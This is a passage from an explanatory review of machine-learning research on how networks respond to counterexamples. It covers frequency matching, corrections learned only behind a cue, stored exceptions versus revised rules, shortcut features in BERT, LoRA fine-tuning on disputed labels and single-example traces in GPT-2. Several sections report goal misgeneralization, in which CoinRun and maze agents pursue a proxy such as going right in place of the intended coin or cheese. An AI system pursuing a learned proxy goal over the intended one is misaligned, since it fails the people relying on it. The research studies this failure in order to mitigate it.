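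These groups were small, so for a long time the swings barely changed the average loss. A developer who watches only the average can miss a conflict over a feature that determines the network's answers to rare cases. Rosenfeld and Risteski found the same pattern in several image networks and in language models. In the language models, one pair of opposing groups was texts where a colon came before "the" and texts where it came before a new line. They did not define an opposing group exactly and selected the groups by eye, so their results do not measure how common such conflicts are.

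In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict across all tokens in language models with 14 million to 472 million weights. The loss fell quickly for about 4,600 to 6,000 steps, then abruptly began to fall much more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which lowering the loss on some tokens raises it on others by nearly as much.

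Their measure of destructive interference, *D*, uses the change in loss on each token, Δℓ, between two points in training:

D = 1 − |sum of all Δℓ| / (sum of all |Δℓ|)

*D* is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the increases and decreases in loss cancel exactly. Suppose the loss on four tokens changes by −0.3, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.1. The changes add up to −0.2 and their absolute values add up to 0.8, so *D* is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, which means that three quarters of the total movement cancelled out.

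Overall progress equals the average size of the individual changes times (1 − *D*), so it can slow because the changes shrink or because *D* rises. In the experiments, *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown, so 1 − *D* fell from 0.5 to 0.05 and cut progress tenfold. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5 over the same period, which cut progress only 1.5-fold. The tokens' losses were still changing considerably, but most of these changes cancelled out.

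This comparison is only arithmetic, so it does not by itself establish why the changes cancelled. Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to opposed gradients, because the gradients predicted the changes in individual losses almost perfectly after the slowdown. They note that their gradient analysis covers single steps, while the measured losses changed over many steps. Opposed gradients may also have shortened the steps themselves, which appears in the comparison as smaller individual changes.

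Some of the opposition is unavoidable. With 99 "yes" examples and one "no", the gradients cancel at the probability that gives the lowest possible loss on the same words. Only a model that can tell the examples apart can do better, and larger models seem to have more capacity to do so. After the slowdown, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 0.9 percent in the smallest model and about 2.4 percent in the 472-million-weight model. Averaged over all weights, gradients opposed each other more strongly in the larger models, but these models also had more weights with low opposition.

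### What tips the balance at equal frequency

If a model's probabilities depended only on how often it saw each answer, a model that saw each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one would give each answer a probability of one half. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small language models trained from scratch. The main data set contained 5,000 mathematical problems, from arithmetic to differentiation, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c.

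Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution favours the correct one even in a model without any preference. Problems in the main data set have twelve possible errors each, on average. If a model has learned that half of the solutions are wrong, but not which error belongs to which problem, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of the twelve errors about 0.04. The correct solution is then twelve times as likely as any single error, although half of the probability goes to errors.

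Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors the data-generating program could have produced. For a model that only matches frequencies, the correct solution's share of this total is exactly 50 percent. The table gives this share and the results of two comparisons against the one error that was in the data, all as percentages.

| Weights | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the data | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | False rule: share |
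|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 49.3 |

In the model with 86 million weights, the correct solution had a 59.0 percent share against random errors, nine points more than frequency matching would give. The two pairwise measures put this excess at about 28 and 37 points, overstating it three- to fourfold. On a second data set, made with a different generator, the share was 59.4 percent at the same model size, and the preference already appeared at 12 million weights.

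The low shares that smaller models gave to correct solutions in the main experiment do not mean that they preferred errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million weights on related data without any errors, the correct solution received only 64.1 percent of the probability, compared with 99.7 percent for a model with 86 million weights. This leakage could hide a weak preference for correct solutions.

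The models showed no preference for the truth over the false rule at any size. The shares in the last column cover only problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long, because shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. A model with 418 million weights and a newer design showed the same contrast, with 56.3 percent against random errors and 49.7 percent against a false rule. The one exception was a different false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Against that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million weights. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

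An earlier version of the paper explained the preference by compression. The correct rules have a short description, whereas random errors need a separate entry for each problem, so a learner that looks for the shortest description of its data should favour the truth. The current version withdraws this explanation. Krestnikov trained models on data with varying numbers of competing false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise tests from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48 percent, because the second rule only split the probability of the errors. In another experiment, lengthening a false rule's description from a table of 1 number to tables of 4, 16 or 64 did not increase the correct solution's share either.

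Errors still have less influence when the model cannot predict them from the problem. The formula for a single step suggests a reason, though the experiment does not test it. Learning one correct solution also helps with other problems of the same type, because the model uses the same weights in the same way for all of them. Learning one solution that follows a consistent false rule likewise helps the model learn the others, but learning one random error does little to help with another because they have little in common.

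How the errors are split also affects the answers a user sees. Suppose 40 texts give the correct answer and 60 give a wrong one, but the wrong texts are divided evenly among twelve errors. At the balance, each error has a probability of 0.05 and the correct answer has 0.40, so a program that picks the likeliest answer prints the correct one. If all 60 wrong texts contained the same error, the program would print that error. The correct answer only has to become more likely than the most common error, which may take far fewer examples than a majority. In Krestnikov's experiments, models with 86 million weights solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5 percent after training on a false rule.

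When wrong training examples follow the same false rule and outnumber the correct ones, a model can come to favor the false answer. A model with 3.5 million weights gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of its training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Random errors had less effect. When there were four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a share of 36.1 percent, or 31.4 percent on problems with equally long solutions. The share would have been 20 percent if the model had matched the training frequencies.

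### Agreement with the majority as a guide

Pretraining can lead a model to favour one side of a conflict even when both answers are equally frequent and equally arbitrary. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. For each person, five short biographies in one style stated one set, and five in another style stated the other. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on all the biographies and tested which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability.

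The version of a fact from newspaper-style texts was more probable than the version from novel-style texts in 63.9 percent of tests, and more probable than the social media version in 60.7 percent. Versions from correctly spelled texts were more probable than those from badly spelled texts in 59.5 percent. Neither newspapers nor scientific reports had an advantage over the other. The newspaper version still won 64.8 percent of tests when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so its advantage did not depend on the test sentences resembling newspaper text. The pairwise comparison is fairer here than in the mathematical problems because both versions were invented facts of the same kind.

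Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned during pretraining which styles tend to agree with the rest of its data. To test this, they put the names of invented newspapers from two groups, A and B, at the start of biographies. For some people, additional texts without a newspaper name supported one version of the facts, in proportions such as nine for A's version to one for B's. For other people, the model saw only one biography from each group. It still tended to favour A's version for these people, and this preference was stronger the more often A had agreed with the additional texts elsewhere. When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the preference stayed close to 50 percent.

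The same treatment removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the additional texts supported both styles equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels' version nine to one. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model to use a feature of the text as evidence, even one it previously treated the opposite way. But all the people in the experiment were fictional, and the researchers did not repeat pretraining with different data. It is plausible that ordinary pretraining creates the preference for formal text in this way, but this is untested.

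The weight of a counterexample therefore depends on more than the number of copies. A correction in a trusted format may count for more than the same correction in a careless one. The effect is modest, since a preference of 64 percent still leaves the other version more probable in more than a third of the tests.

### Learning both answers

A model can learn both answers, rather than compromise between them, if something in the input reveals which one will follow. Suppose all the texts that say "no" about the weka begin with the name of a particular bird guide, and the texts that say "yes" do not. The model can then learn "no" after the guide's name and "yes" otherwise, and bring the loss on both groups close to zero. Frequency matching still holds, but separately for each kind of input the model can distinguish.

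The gradients favour this solution. Examples with and without the guide's name push their shared weights in opposite directions. A weight that is active only when the name appears is pushed by the "no" examples alone, so nothing cancels their effect. By contrast, a reward model that doesn't receive each rater's income or instructions as input has to merge the raters' conflicting preferences. It could learn both if it had that information.

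A language model can use such a cue only if it comes before the answer, because the model predicts each token from the text that precedes it. Li and colleagues found a sign of this in the model's internal activity. The activity for names from the same group became similar when the newspaper names came at the start of the biographies, but the groups stayed mixed when the newspaper names came at the end, after the facts.

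Krestnikov studied what happens when a cue reveals which of several errors to expect. Each training text had an even chance of being correct, and nothing in the problem revealed whether it would be. But when a text was wrong, a feature of the problem could determine the error. In the easiest case, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the correct product. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability for a model with 474 million weights on problems it had not seen in training.

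| What selected the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A calculation with all the numbers, which the model did not learn | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer kept an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. With the one-digit cue, the correct answer's share fell below one half, and the contrast with random errors persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion weights. The correct answer was still more probable than the false answer selected by the digit, with a 65.1 percent share when only those two were compared. A share below one half may also reflect lower confidence in the correct calculation, which the saved results cannot distinguish from a shift towards the errors. The experiment does show that a learnable pattern is enough for falsehoods to escape the disadvantage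 of random errors, even if they don't follow a single simple rule.

A source's name can work as a more general cue for how much to learn from a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) propose in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn to use this cue in training without anyone setting that as a goal. The newspaper experiment by Li and colleagues fits this proposal, since the model applied what it had learned about a source to people for whom it had no other evidence. But looking credible may not be enough, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that varying the apparent credibility of documents written to implant a fact had little effect.

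When a model learns by cue, a correction may never change its answer to the plain question. Consider a model with two weights, one that applies to every question about the weka and one that applies only when the guide's name comes first. The log-odds of "no" is the sum of the weights that apply. The model starts with a 0.05 probability of "no", with or without the name. It then trains at a learning rate of 1 on equal numbers of "no" examples with the name and "yes" examples without it.

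During the first nine steps, the correction spreads through the shared weight, and the probability of "no" for the plain question rises from 0.05 to 0.23. As the second weight grows, the examples with the name push the shared weight up less, and the "yes" examples push it back down. After 100 steps, the model gives "no" a probability of about 0.96 when the guide's name comes first and about 0.06 when it does not. If the same "no" examples had not included the guide's name, both probabilities would have settled at 0.50. A developer who writes and tests all the corrections in one recognisable format would see them work, but most users would never see the corrected answer.

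## Why a counterexample often becomes an exception and not a new rule

The word "weka", like a bird guide's name, can limit how far a correction spreads, because it sets the counterexample apart from sentences about other rails. A large network can therefore fit the counterexample in two ways. Training may change the feature behind the rule so that being a rail is weaker evidence of flight, which also changes the answers for other rails. Or it may leave that feature alone and use spare capacity, meaning weights that hardly affect other answers, to change the answer for the weka. Both solutions bring the loss on the weka example close to zero, so that loss alone is not enough to tell which one the network has reached.

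### How gradient descent divides the change

A model with two weights allows both solutions. Its output is *aw* for an ordinary rail and *aw* + *bv* for the weka. All rails share the weight *w*, while *v* applies only to the weka, and *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two corresponding input features. The target is 1 for "flies" and −1 for "does not fly", and the loss is half the squared error. The model initially outputs 1 for every rail.

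The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the residual times the strength of that weight's feature. A step on the weka with residual *r* and learning rate η therefore changes *w* by −η*ra* and *v* by −η*rb*. These changes shift the output for the weka by −η*ra*² and −η*rb*², respectively. While the model trains only on the weka, the shared feature accounts for *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²) of the correction at every step. The table shows the outputs once the model fits the weka exactly.

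| Strength of shared feature | Strength of weka's own feature | Part of the correction that is shared | Weka | Other rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/5 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/5 | −1 | 0.6 |

With a strong shared feature, one counterexample is enough to ground every rail. With a strong feature of the weka's own, the other rails keep their answer. (Adam's first step moves both weights equally far, so the shared part would start at *a*/(*a* + *b*).)

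Adding examples that agree with the rule changes this result. Suppose both strengths are 1 and each batch contains the weka and nine flying rails, with a learning rate of 1. The first step lowers *w* from 1 to 0.8 and *v* from 0 to −0.2. Each flying rail now has a residual of −0.2, so together they push *w* up by 1.8 while the weka pushes it down by 1.6, and *w* rises from the second step on. Only the weka uses *v*, so *v* keeps falling as long as the weka has a residual. After seven steps the weka's output is just below zero and the other rails' outputs are 0.89. After 30 steps the outputs are −0.89 and 0.99. In the end *w* is back at 1 and *v* is −2, so the whole correction is stored in *v* as an exception for the weka.

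In a real network, *v* corresponds to any part of the internal activity that the weka sentence shares with few other examples, and a bigger network usually has more of it. The model starts with the neighbours already fitted, so it also leaves out the early phase of Ren's zig-zag path, in which training on the neighbours pulls the prediction for an odd example towards their label.

### Evidence that networks store exceptions

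Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that deep networks can fit arbitrary labels and still generalise. This result challenged the classical view of learning, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). On that view, a model flexible enough to fit noise should do badly on new cases.

Storing exceptions may be necessary for good predictions, as Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He counts a training example's label as memorised if the model gives it after training on the full data but probably wouldn't if that example were left out. Many data sets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each very rare. Feldman holds that the main obstacle to accuracy on such data is the shortage of examples of the rare kinds, not noise in the labels. If a kind occurs once in training, the model has to take its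 label from that single example or guess from dissimilar ones.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 training examples contradict the general rule, and each is the only example of its kind. Each kind also makes up one in 10,000 future cases. Of the 500 labels, 400 are correct and 100 are mistakes. A model that always follows the rule gets the 400 true exceptions wrong, which is 4 percent of future cases. A model that memorises all 500 examples gets only the 100 mislabelled kinds wrong, which is 1 percent.

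According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, you cannot distinguish the 400 examples from the 100 by using gradients or by measuring how strongly each example affects the model's answer to that example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical data.

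None of this shows how a language model stores an exception. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined the internal workings of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that they had trained from scratch. One four-layer model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 sums, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct answer in every digit, so correct addition could not produce any part of it.

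The model learned the rule before it learned the exceptions. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen their correct answers. After about step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then converted the activity after each layer into a prediction, as if the network ended there. On the memorised wrong sums, the prediction after the second of three intermediate stages matched the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. One layer later, it matched the correct digit about 0 percent of the time and the memorised one about 100 percent of the time. The model evidently still worked towards the correct sum and replaced the result near the end.

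The researchers used a second task to test whether the exception depended on the rule. An eight-layer model answered questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is, which requires finding the mentor first. A model that had simply stored a wrong answer for "Adam, mentor, crush" would not need to identify the mentor. But when the researchers erased the mentor from the model's internal activity, the memorised wrong answers became much less probable too. So the exception was a small adjustment on top of the rule's calculation, and the spare capacity was not a separate store that the network used instead of the rule. Results were similar when 2 or 10 percent of the labels were wrong, though Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse at some higher rate.

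A network's weights can still contain a rule that its answers no longer follow. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112. At the highest noise level, 80 percent of the labels were random errors, leaving about 1,280 correct examples and 5,100 wrong ones. The networks got many new sums wrong. In a network that has learned this kind of addition, each neuron's weights follow a regular wave. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron and deleted the rest, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The deleted part held most of the memorised errors. Because these errors were random, they did not support another rule that could have displaced addition.

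The two experiments gave different results on timing. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones. They attribute this to using the entire training set at every step, which can let a wrongly labelled example produce a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. The task may also contribute, since networks often memorise modular sums long before they learn the rule, but it can't be the whole explanation because Liu and Lu saw the same order on handwritten digits. Stopping training early therefore doesn't reliably produce a network that has learned the rule without the exceptions.

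### How many counterexamples displace a misleading feature

In these experiments, the original rule was right and the exceptions were errors. Developers usually have the opposite problem, where the network relies on a misleading feature and the counterexamples point to a better one. Under frequency matching, a new answer to one fixed question must appear in half of the examples to become the most likely answer. But a much smaller share of counterexamples can stop a network from relying on a misleading feature, because a better rule fits both the counterexamples and the ordinary data.

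The share depends on how easily a model can extract and use each feature, as well as how well the feature predicts the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls the first availability and the second predictivity, which it defines as the proportion of examples in which the feature agrees with the label. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks sometimes favour an easy feature over a more predictive one.

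In a well-known example, BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge" because the words were the same. BERT used this shortcut even though ten percent of the training examples with such overlap contradicted it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* what determines whether such a share is enough to stop a model from using a shortcut.

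The researchers began with 200,000 artificial sequences of ten numbers and a small network that read each sequence in order. A target feature always determined the label. At first, a misleading feature, the presence of the number 2, occurred in exactly the sequences that had the target feature. They then replaced between 0.1 and 50 percent of the data with counterexamples that contained a 2 but not the target feature.

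When the target was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors on new counterexamples once counterexamples made up 0.1 percent of the training data, or 200 sequences. But it still relied on the presence of a 2 when the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, even after training on a large share of counterexamples. The network could detect equal numbers, but this was much harder than detecting a 2.

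The team measured that difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representation of each input. A classifier needs few examples to learn an easily extracted feature, so that feature's labels take few bits. The target's relative extractability is the misleading feature's description length divided by the target's.

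The next experiment used 20 sets of generated English sentences and pretrained language models, fine-tuned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one set, "ever" was allowed only within the reach of a negation, and the shortcut was to accept any sentence with a negative word. One counterexample was "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". Each run started from 2,000 examples. For each set, the team recorded the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the target was more extractable, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models tended to adopt it without any counterexamples.

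These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. But pretraining does seem to change which features a model relies on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, came to rely on grammatical features over superficial ones only after abundant pretraining. One model may therefore revise its rule in response to counterexamples that another learns as exceptions.

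Reinforcement learning has a similar bias, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

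Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a program that moved right with random jumps. To account for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by chance. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, their agents went for the coin far more often, and they did so even more when the share was higher.

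Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2 percent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares from 0.001 to 10 percent in three simpler maze games. In two of the games, a mouse must find cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in the other. In the third, the agent earns rewards for opening chests but may learn to hoard keys. The table compares the results with those from language and CoinRun.

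| Task | Misleading feature | Effect of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, target "contains 1" | contains 2 | 0.1% is enough |
| Number sequences, target "first equals last" | contains 2 | a large share still fails |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | same words | 10% of the overlapping pairs is not enough |
| CoinRun | right-hand end | 2% helps greatly; less is untested |
| Cheese on a dish | dish | about 1% is enough |
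| Cheese in the corner | corner | about 10% is needed |
| Keys and chests | keys | about 10% is needed |

The figures differ by a factor of at least 100, so no single percentage of counterexamples is enough in every case. Small shares fail partly because pursuing the wrong goal on a few levels barely lowers the agent's average reward. Suppose the reward on each level is at most 1, and the two goals conflict on 1 percent of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal and earns nothing on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training can end with any agent whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can end with this one.

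The proposed remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, meaning those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A second program finds these levels and replays them, which makes rare counterexamples common in training. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when counterexamples made up 1 percent of the training levels, while ordinary training failed. The strongest version worked in all three games even at 0.001 percent, but it used the exact best score for each level, which a developer seldom knows. The same search with an estimated best score did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Rare counterexamples can therefore displace a misleading feature if training finds them and replays them often, but this requires a reliable measure of regret.

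### Disputed examples under low-rank fine-tuning

If exceptions take up spare capacity, a model with less spare capacity should store fewer exceptions. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, appears to offer a way to test this because it reduces the number of trainable weights. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each selected weight matrix, then adds their product to that matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. At rank 4, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers for a 768 by 768 weight matrix instead of 589,824.

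Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, followed examples on which people disagree. The task was again to judge how two sentences relate, with three possible labels. About 1,500 examples from SNLI, a standard dataset, had labels from 100 people each. The models trained on four fifths of these examples, using the majority's label as the answer, and on 20,000 ordinary ones. Steele called an example contested if the votes were widely split, for instance 55, 35 and 10. The table gives the average change in loss on contested examples from the first to the last measurement. A positive number means the model fitted them less well at the end.

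| Model | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 16 | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (125 million weights) | +0.170 | +0.161 | −0.751 |
| BERT (110 million) | +0.076 | +0.161 | −0.711 |
| DistilBERT (66 million) | +0.058 | +0.119 | −0.547 |
| DeBERTa v3 (183 million) | +0.019 | +0.050 | −0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | +0.085 | +0.112 | not run |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | +0.098 | +0.131 | not run |

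The loss fell in every row on examples where people agreed. According to Steele, it rose on contested examples mainly because the low rank left too little capacity to fit both groups. Doubtful majority labels do not seem to be the cause, because the loss rose just as much when RoBERTa trained on the full distribution of votes.

The comparison between ranks is evidence against this explanation. If a lack of room caused the rise, the rise should be smaller at rank 16, but it was larger in five of the six models and in all three models that Steele tested on a second collection, MNLI. Only RoBERTa on SNLI showed a smaller rise at rank 16, and the small difference was well within the variation between runs.

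Slow training could produce the same result. Steele used one learning rate for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, and the LoRA models learned less overall. RoBERTa's loss on uncontested examples fell by 0.586 at rank 4, 0.675 at rank 16 and 1.054 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models may have stopped after learning the common pattern but before learning the exceptions to it. If so, models with a higher rank would learn the common pattern better, and would do worse on the contested examples before they improved. Longer LoRA runs, with a learning rate tuned for each rank, would distinguish between the two explanations.

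Liu and Lu's experiments give better evidence that capacity matters. When they restricted small networks with a strong penalty on large weights, the networks often gave the correct answer even for training examples with wrong labels, which means they had learned the rule without learning those exceptions.

### When exceptions add up to a rule

The argument so far assumes that the counterexamples have little in common. When they share something, as flightless island rails do, a model can learn a new rule from enough of them.

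The two-weight model can show how counterexamples share a correction if we add a third kind of weight, which applies to all island rails. The flying rails in the data all live on mainlands, so they hold the general rail weight at 1 but do not affect the island weight. The model trains on *m* flightless island rails, each with its own weight. Every counterexample changes the island weight, but each bird's own weight changes only when the model trains on that bird. With all strengths equal to 1, the island weight ends up with *m*/(*m* + 1) of the correction.

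For an island rail that was not in the training data, the output falls from 1 to 0 after one counterexample, to −0.5 after three different ones and to −0.8 after nine. Gradient descent in this model ends at the solution with the smallest total squared change in the weights. Learning nine separate exceptions would require a squared change of 36, while mostly changing the shared weight requires only 3.6. If one counterexample were repeated nine times instead, the output for an unseen island rail would still end at 0, because every repetition also changes that bird's own weight.

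The strength of the island feature, *a*, represents its availability. The answer for unseen island rails flips once the number of different counterexamples, *m*, exceeds 1/*a*². If the island feature is a tenth as strong as the birds' own features, the flip requires more than 100 different counterexamples, and until then they remain mostly exceptions. This agrees with the direction of Lovering and colleagues' results, although nobody has shown that real thresholds follow an inverse square.

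Networks can also switch from stored answers to a rule without any new examples. In grokking, a network first memorises its training set and much later, after further training on the same data, begins to answer new cases correctly. Modular addition is the standard example. But more training does not always help much. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze game with the dish, training for substantially longer made the agents only slightly more robust.

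The rule can also change gradually. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in an upper-right region, then enlarged that region step by step. The agents found cheese elsewhere more and more often, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly found that agents reached the cheese in more parts of the maze as the share of counterexamples grew. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A set of counterexamples may therefore revise the rule for nearby cases first, and a developer who tests only those cases would overestimate how widely the rule has changed.

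Researchers have found all these thresholds by training models with different shares of counterexamples and then testing them. To predict a threshold, they would need to measure how available a feature is before training. *Sometimes less is more* lists several competing measures. Some define an available feature as one that a small model can learn, others as one that a simple classifier can read from an untrained network. Lovering and colleagues' measure comes closest to predicting a threshold, but they tested it on models far smaller than today's, with one known shortcut and one known target. A developer correcting a large language model often doesn't know which feature produced the error or which one the counterexamples will strengthen.

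## What a single example leaves in a finished model, and when a few are enough

The thresholds so far apply to groups of counterexamples. To measure what a single example contributes to a finished model, a researcher has to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, keeping everything else the same. The second run takes as much compute as the first, so researchers usually estimate the difference instead.

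### One changed row among 2.4 million

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured this directly on a small scale. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They used eight random seeds, each of which fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, and trained four versions for each seed. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows in three of the versions. The new row contained a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964, in the first version, a passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist, in the second, and random characters in the third. The fourth version, called the twin, kept its original row. Up to that step, the four versions for each seed had weights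 that were identical to the last bit, so any later difference comes from the changed row.

Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage predicted it slightly better than the models trained on the other one. The loss was lower by 0.039 nats for the passage about Harrington and by 0.044 for the one about Nicol. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A loss lower by 0.04 nats means a token's probability is about 4 percent higher, such as 0.104 instead of 0.100.) The effect had the same direction for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

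Some effect could still have remained undetected. At the end of training, the smallest difference the experiment would detect four times out of five was 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage, so it would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.039. For the Nicol passage the figure was 0.079, nearly twice the effect measured at fifty steps, so the test could easily have missed an effect that had not faded at all. The evidence for fading therefore rests mainly on one passage about one invented pianist. Speck and Shepard also added this measurement after seeing their main results.

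Their main comparison, chosen in advance, was whether the real and the invented subject left different traces in the finished model. They detected no difference. But the passage about Nicol was familiar as well as true, because his name occurs four times elsewhere in the training text, and a single pair of passages cannot separate the effect of truth from that of familiarity.

### How far the weights moved

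The weights stayed different from what they would have been without the changed row. Speck and Shepard measured the straight-line distance between each changed run's weights and its twin's. For the Harrington runs, this distance averaged 1.4 at fifty steps, 220 halfway through training and 237 at the end. It kept growing after the model had read the passage, while the advantage in predicting that passage disappeared. Slightly different weights produce slightly different gradients on the same data, and these differences accumulate.

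The distance hardly depended on the text. At every measured step, the distance moved by the runs with Nicol or random characters was within 2 percent of the distance moved by those with Harrington. Averaged over all three texts, the final distance was 44.1 percent of the distance between two twins with different seeds.

Speck and Shepard compared what the models compute by measuring the loss barrier between them. They mixed the weights of two finished models in 21 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and tested each mixture on text that neither model had trained on. The barrier is the largest rise in loss above the straight line between the losses of the two original models. It averaged 0.15 nats between a changed run and its twin, which is 3.0 percent of the 4.93 nats between twins with different seeds. The changed run and its twin lie in the same basin, a connected region of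 weights with low loss.

A network with four weights shows why the two measures can disagree. Each of its two units multiplies the input by an incoming and an outgoing weight, and the network adds the results. The first unit's weights are both 1 and the second unit's are both 0, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Swapping the units changes no output but moves the weights a distance of 2. Halfway between the two networks, all four weights are 0.5, and the output for that input is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the target is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 0 for both networks and 0.25 halfway between them.

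Two seeds differ partly through such reordering, which increases both the distance and the barrier between them. Speck and Shepard therefore regard 44.1 percent as a lower bound. The 3.0 percent also needs caution, because the mixtures of two seeds reach a loss of about 8.1, where it has little room left to rise. The comparison still shows that the distance the weights have moved is a poor measure of a correction, since a row of random characters moved them just as far.

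These results all come from one model size, one collection of text and one point early in training. A passage shown near the end of training would have had fewer later steps to erase it. A larger model might also have learned more from seeing the passage once.

### Repeated exposures

Facts that a model can recall have usually appeared more than once in its training data. Speck and Shepard cite Chang and colleagues' *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) as an earlier experiment that inserted information into real training data and then tested whether the model recalled it. Whether repeated exposures add up depends on how much of the gain from each one lasts until the next.

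Suppose, for simplicity, that the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01, each exposure adds 1 to its log-odds, and any gain halves every 1,000 steps. The table shows where the probability settles after many exposures.

| Steps between exposures | Just after an exposure | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

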